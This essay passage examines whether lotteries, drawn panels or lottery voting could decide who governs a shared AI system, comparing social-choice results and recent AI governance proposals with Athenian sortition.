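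A group does not need a majority to win votes if the other members are not organised. Suppose that fifty of the 500 councillors always voted together and each of the other 450 voted by tossing a coin. The fifty would win about 99 votes in 100. Real councillors did not vote at random, and on most questions the others would lean heavily to one side, but a small bloc could decide many close votes.

Caserta and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a mathematical model of a parliament. In their model, members of two parties always support their own side's bills, while members chosen by lot judge each bill for themselves. Adding members chosen by lot makes the parliament more efficient, up to a point. But the result depends on these members acting independently, and fifty friends on the Athenian Council would not have. Still, their group would have had to form a new bloc each year from whichever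 of its members were drawn.

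## Drawing lots for control of a shared AI system

The Athenians drew lots for posts whose powers the law had already fixed. Some modern writers want to use lots for a more open question, namely who should decide how powerful AI systems behave. Suppose a million people depend on one AI system to run their shared budget, power grid and hospital network. Their aims conflict, so somebody has to decide whose aims the system follows.

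A lottery could assign control of a shared AI system in several ways. In a permanent draw, one person wins control for good. Under rotating control, one person holds it for a short term, perhaps a day or a month, and then a new draw picks a successor. With a drawn panel, several hundred people picked at random set the system's rules by majority vote.

A lottery for permanent control has no Athenian precedent, since no Athenian ever won lasting power over the city by lot. Rotating control resembles the Council's one-day presidency, although the president did not make policy. The drawn panel resembles both the Council and the juries, but it is closer to a jury because a jury's vote settled the case, while the Council's proposals usually went to the Assembly for a decision.

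### Random dictatorship

Economists use the term random dictatorship for the rule behind the permanent draw, which is to pick one person at random and do what that person most wants. Nobody can gain by misstating their wishes under this rule. In ordinary elections people can, and those whose favourite has no chance often vote for the less bad of the two leading candidates. Under random dictatorship, a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it decides everything, so a voter can only lose by writing down anything except a true first choice.

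The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that very few voting rules share this property. In the 1970s he and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, when there are at least three options and each can win, the only rule without chance that is safe from strategic voting is one that always picks the same voter's favorite.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. According to *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015), he proved that any strategy-proof rule must be a lottery over two types of rule. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot. A duple rule lets only two options win, for instance by picking two at random and holding a majority vote between them. A duple rule can therefore choose an option even when everybody prefers a third. If the rule must also never choose an option when everybody prefers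 another, it must be a lottery over dictators. If it must treat all voters equally as well, each must have the same chance of being the dictator.

The theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of random dictatorship that allows ties can be both strategy-proof and efficient, in the sense that no other lottery would suit everyone better. This is a serious limitation for a shared AI system, because most people would have no opinion on most of the choices it faced.

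### Lottery voting

The American legal scholar Akhil Amar, in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), applied the rule to electing representatives. Citizens vote in local districts as usual, but officials then draw one ballot in each district, and the candidate named on it wins. A candidate with 60 per cent of the votes has a 60 per cent chance of the seat.

Over a whole legislature, the luck mostly evens out. Amar calculates that a party with 5 per cent of the vote in each of 100 districts would win between two and eight seats at least nine times in ten, and would win none less than once in 150 elections. Under majority rule it would never win a seat. Gerrymandering would also become pointless, because moving voters between districts of equal size does not change the number of seats a party can expect.

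Amar also thinks that candidates would behave differently. A representative supported by 60 per cent of voters might consider a policy with a 90 per cent chance of winning over another 30 per cent of voters and a 10 per cent chance of driving away half of the existing supporters. Under majority rule the representative would not adopt it, because 60 per cent is enough to win and the policy risks defeat. Under lottery voting the policy raises the expected chance of re-election from 60 to 84 per cent.

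However, Amar would not use lottery voting to fill a single powerful office. If 2 per cent of people vote for eccentrics, on average one legislator in fifty will be an eccentric, who can do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse a state. Amar also rejects it for votes on individual laws, because the losers could propose the same law again the next day and might win that draw. And if the office were attractive enough, everyone might vote for themselves, which would turn lottery voting into a plain lottery. Amar suggests preventing this by excluding candidates with less than about 1 per cent of the vote. Control of a powerful AI system would be more attractive than any seat in a legislature, so people would have more reason to vote for themselves.

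Each of these objections applies to the permanent draw, and the first also applies to rotating control. If two people in every hundred would do serious and lasting damage, a permanent draw has a 2 per cent chance of picking one. With a new draw every day, the chance of picking at least one within 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, and within a year it is practically certain. Rotation is safer only if successors can undo anything a holder does.

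### What the lot costs when a compromise exists

Suppose 100 people share the system. Sixty want to spend a common fund on housing (option A), and forty want to spend it on a hospital (option B). People rate their favourite at 1 and the other side's favourite at 0. A compromise would pay for most of both, and everybody rates it at 0.9.

| How the group decides | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Total |
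|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one person, who picks a favourite | 0.6 on average | 0.4 on average | 52 |
| Majority vote for first choices | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Adopt the compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |

The compromise is nobody's first choice, so the draw never selects it, even though everyone would do better with the compromise than with the lottery. This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, whose test of efficiency depends only on how people rank the options, not on how far apart they rate them. The compromise comes second on every ballot, and it would still come second if everyone rated it at 0.1.

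Asking people to rate the options and choosing the one with the highest total encourages them to lie. If everyone is honest, the compromise scores 90 and option A scores 60. If the sixty who want A rate the compromise at zero, its score falls to 36 and A wins. Any rating below 0.4 from all sixty would be enough for A to win. An AI system that added up its users' stated wishes would have the same weakness.

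The lot can still help people reach the compromise if they use it as the fallback when talks fail. If the fallback is a majority vote, the sixty have no reason to accept 0.9, since they can get 1 by refusing. They can expect only 0.6 from a draw, so both sides gain by agreeing beforehand. The agreement has to bind the winner, who would otherwise prefer to ignore it. It also has to cover nearly everyone, which is much harder with a million people than with a hundred.

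Rotating control by daily draw gives the same averages but leaves less to luck. Over a year, the sixty would hold power on about 219 days and the forty on about 146. If each day counted separately, they would get roughly 0.6 and 0.4, again well short of 0.9. Amar argues that a majority unsure of keeping office has a reason to treat the minority better, and a group that expected to lose control tomorrow might well agree to the compromise today.

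The case for drawing lots is stronger when no compromise is possible. Amar cites an 1842 American court ruling about an overloaded lifeboat, which held that if some passengers had to die to save the rest, lots should decide who, circumstances permitting. Unlike a place in a lifeboat, people can often share an AI system, because the system can do different things for different users.

### How large a panel has to be

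A drawn panel can find the compromise if its members look for it. Suppose that a large population divides 60 to 40 between A and B, with the same ratings as before, and that officials draw a panel from it. The result depends both on the size of the panel and on how its members vote:

| People drawn | Chance that the compromise wins, if members choose the option with the highest total value to the panel | Chance that A wins, if members vote for their favourites |
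|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 3 | 72 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 5 | 91 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 9 | 99 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 101 | Practically certain | 98 per cent |

If members consider one another's interests, even a small panel nearly always does well. If they vote only for themselves, a larger panel follows the majority more closely, and the minority's chance of getting its way falls from 40 per cent under random dictatorship, where one person decides, to 2 per cent with a panel of 101.

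Modern citizens' assemblies often guard against this by requiring more than a bare majority. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies that would give or refuse consent to uses of people's data, organisers often pass on only recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members support. A panel of 100 drawn from the 60–40 population would contain more than 75 supporters of A less than once in a thousand draws. Neither side could win alone, so they would have to compromise or leave things as they were, which would suit whoever already controlled the system.

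In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) study panel size more generally. They represent people and options as points in space, where a person's distance from an option measures how much they dislike it. The panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance from its own members, and the researchers compare that option's total distance from the whole population with the smallest possible. If the panel is one person drawn by lot, the expected total is less than three times the smallest possible. Any method that picks a small panel without using chance can lead to a total nearly five times the smallest.

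Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a large enough random panel comes arbitrarily close to the best option, and that the size it needs depends on the number of options and the accuracy required, not on the population. With ten options, their formula gives 93 members for an expected result within twice the best, 399 for one within 50 per cent of it, and 11,970 for one within 10 per cent. Doubling the number of options to twenty raises the last figure only to about 12,800. These panels are large enough for the worst possible case, and ordinary cases need far fewer people. When the researchers drew panels of up to forty from Austrian and American survey data, the average result quickly approached the best possible.

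Their guarantee for a single person does not cover the example with A, B and the compromise. When preferences are measured as distances, an option can be close to both sides only if the sides are close to each other, but in the example each group rates the other's favourite at zero. The group's total shortfall from a perfect 1 for each person averages 48 under the draw and is 10 under the compromise. The draw is 4.8 times as bad, which exceeds the bound of three, so that bound holds only for some kinds of disagreement.

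In rare cases, a random panel can be very unrepresentative. Caragiannis and colleagues tested a method that sorts similar people into groups of equal size and draws one member from each, much as the Athenians reserved Council seats for each deme. For panels of at least three, even the worst draw gives a result within a factor of 127 of the best. This guarantee is so loose that it is mainly of theoretical interest, but in the survey data the grouped draw also did better than the plain one on average.

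Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, reach similar conclusions for other kinds of decision, such as dividing a budget among projects. Halving the error takes about four times as many members, and having more projects also raises the number needed. But when a panel has to choose a single point for everyone, the chance of a choice far from the best one falls very quickly as the panel grows, from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand when its size roughly doubles. By contrast, American juries have twelve members by tradition, which Brustle and colleagues trace to a Welsh king said to have copied the number of the Apostles in 725.

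Both groups of researchers assume that organisers draw from the whole population and that everyone picked agrees to serve, which is not true of modern assemblies.

Some questions about an AI system have a right answer, such as whether a new version is safe to release. The classic result on such questions is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, which *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (2021) takes as a starting point. Under the theorem, if each member of a group is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each member is right 55 per cent of the time, a panel of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time and a panel of 1,001 almost always. If each member is right only 45 per cent of the time, the panel of 101 is right 16 per cent of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply if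 members have all heard the same misleading expert, because their judgments are then not independent.

A panel of 500 can represent a billion people about as well as it represented the citizens of Athens, but it cannot give each person the same share in power. At least half of the Athenian citizens who reached thirty served on the Council. If a new panel of 500 were drawn every year from a billion people, each person would have about one chance in 40,000 of serving in fifty years.

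### Proposals and trials

The writers who want to use the lot in governing AI propose using it to choose panels, and none proposes choosing a controller that way, either permanently or for a short term. They differ on what a panel should decide and who would have to obey it.

A Fortune article (2023) called for randomly chosen citizens to deliberate on AI under the authority of the United Nations, with former members of such assemblies on the body that ran the process. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues in *AI Governance* that selection by lottery should underpin the whole field. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* traces citizens' assemblies back to ancient Athens. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), has the most elaborate scheme, with separate juries for safety,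 the economy, rights and global resources, and another to settle conflicts between them.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a three-stage plan. AI companies would first use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the resulting draft online with AI moderators. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country would lead up to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier results. Landemore compares the finished text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring. The global assembly would therefore have less direct power than an Athenian jury.

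A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) called for a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help slow the development of the most advanced systems. Landemore and Tang argue that rival companies and countries would all do better by slowing down together, but that none will do so without trusting the others. In their view, inspectors cannot provide that trust if the companies hire them and set the limits they apply.

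Companies have run several consultations, which Landemore describes:

| Organiser and date | People involved | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time, in several countries | AI chatbots |
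| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | What people use AI for and hope to do with it |

Landemore does not describe any of these trials as a lottery. The one that came closest to setting an AI system's behaviour was run in 2023 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology. They trained a model on principles the public had suggested, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than a model trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team, advised by the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore also advised a programme in which OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views. She says it led to nothing on the scale of the company's reach.

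Researchers have also used deliberating groups to judge how AI models behave. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how a model shifts its users' opinions with how discussion shifted participants' opinions in four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. In a deliberative poll, people give their opinions on a list of proposals, discuss them in small groups and then answer again. One of the polls was Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, which included questions about how human-like they should be.

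The blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that such assemblies are good at stating a society's values and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It says they are poorly suited to finding out why a system has failed, which takes speed and expert knowledge, and to directing the response to an emergency, though they could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. The Athenians divided the work similarly when the Assembly gave a general his orders, left the campaign to him and sent his accounts to a jury.

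### Where the parallel with Athens breaks down

The Athenians agreed on who was in the pool because the demes kept lists of citizens. A worldwide AI system has no such register. If organisers draw from its users, they leave out people whom the system affects but who do not use it, and anyone can gain extra chances by creating more accounts. Somebody who added 250,000 false accounts to a million real ones would hold a fifth of the entries. Landemore admits that a consultation of AI users might not represent humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that people later corrected them instead of throwing them out. The Athenian pool excluded women too. But people can correct an exclusion later only if they keep the power to change the rules, and a draw with a permanent result gives that power away.

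Athenian officials served short terms and then faced an audit. The audit worked because by then the official was an ordinary citizen again and could lose his property and his rights. Someone who controlled a powerful AI system permanently would never become an ordinary citizen again. Someone who controlled it for a short term would, unless they used the system to change the rules of the next draw or to hide what they had done. A similar audit would therefore need records that the controller could not alter, even by using the system.

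In Athens, the Assembly could overrule the officials drawn by lot. In the company trials, the company held that power, since it could adopt or ignore what participants recommended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Athens supports this point, because its drawn bodies worked within a community that met several times a month and had the final say.

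The Athenians also elected their generals rather than drawing lots for their most dangerous job, so they might have elected the controller of a powerful AI system too. An election would at least let voters look for competence and re-elect a controller who did well.

But the Athenians did not trust their elected generals either, and in 406 BC they dismissed nearly the whole board after a victory. Elected generals kept command only as long as the citizens allowed it, so the Athenian example counts against giving anyone permanent control of a shared AI system, whether by election or by lot.

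Citizens also probably could not remove the controller of an AI system as easily as Athenians could remove a general. An Athenian general needed thousands of men to row his ships and fight his battles, and many of them were voters. A controller whose system did most of the work would need the cooperation of far fewer people and could more easily ignore a vote of dismissal.

A group could also draw lots to choose the people who pick the controller. Amar notes that James Wilson proposed at the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 that electors drawn by lot from the national legislature should choose the president. Supporters argued that nobody could plot with the electors if nobody knew who they would be. The delegates did not adopt the idea.
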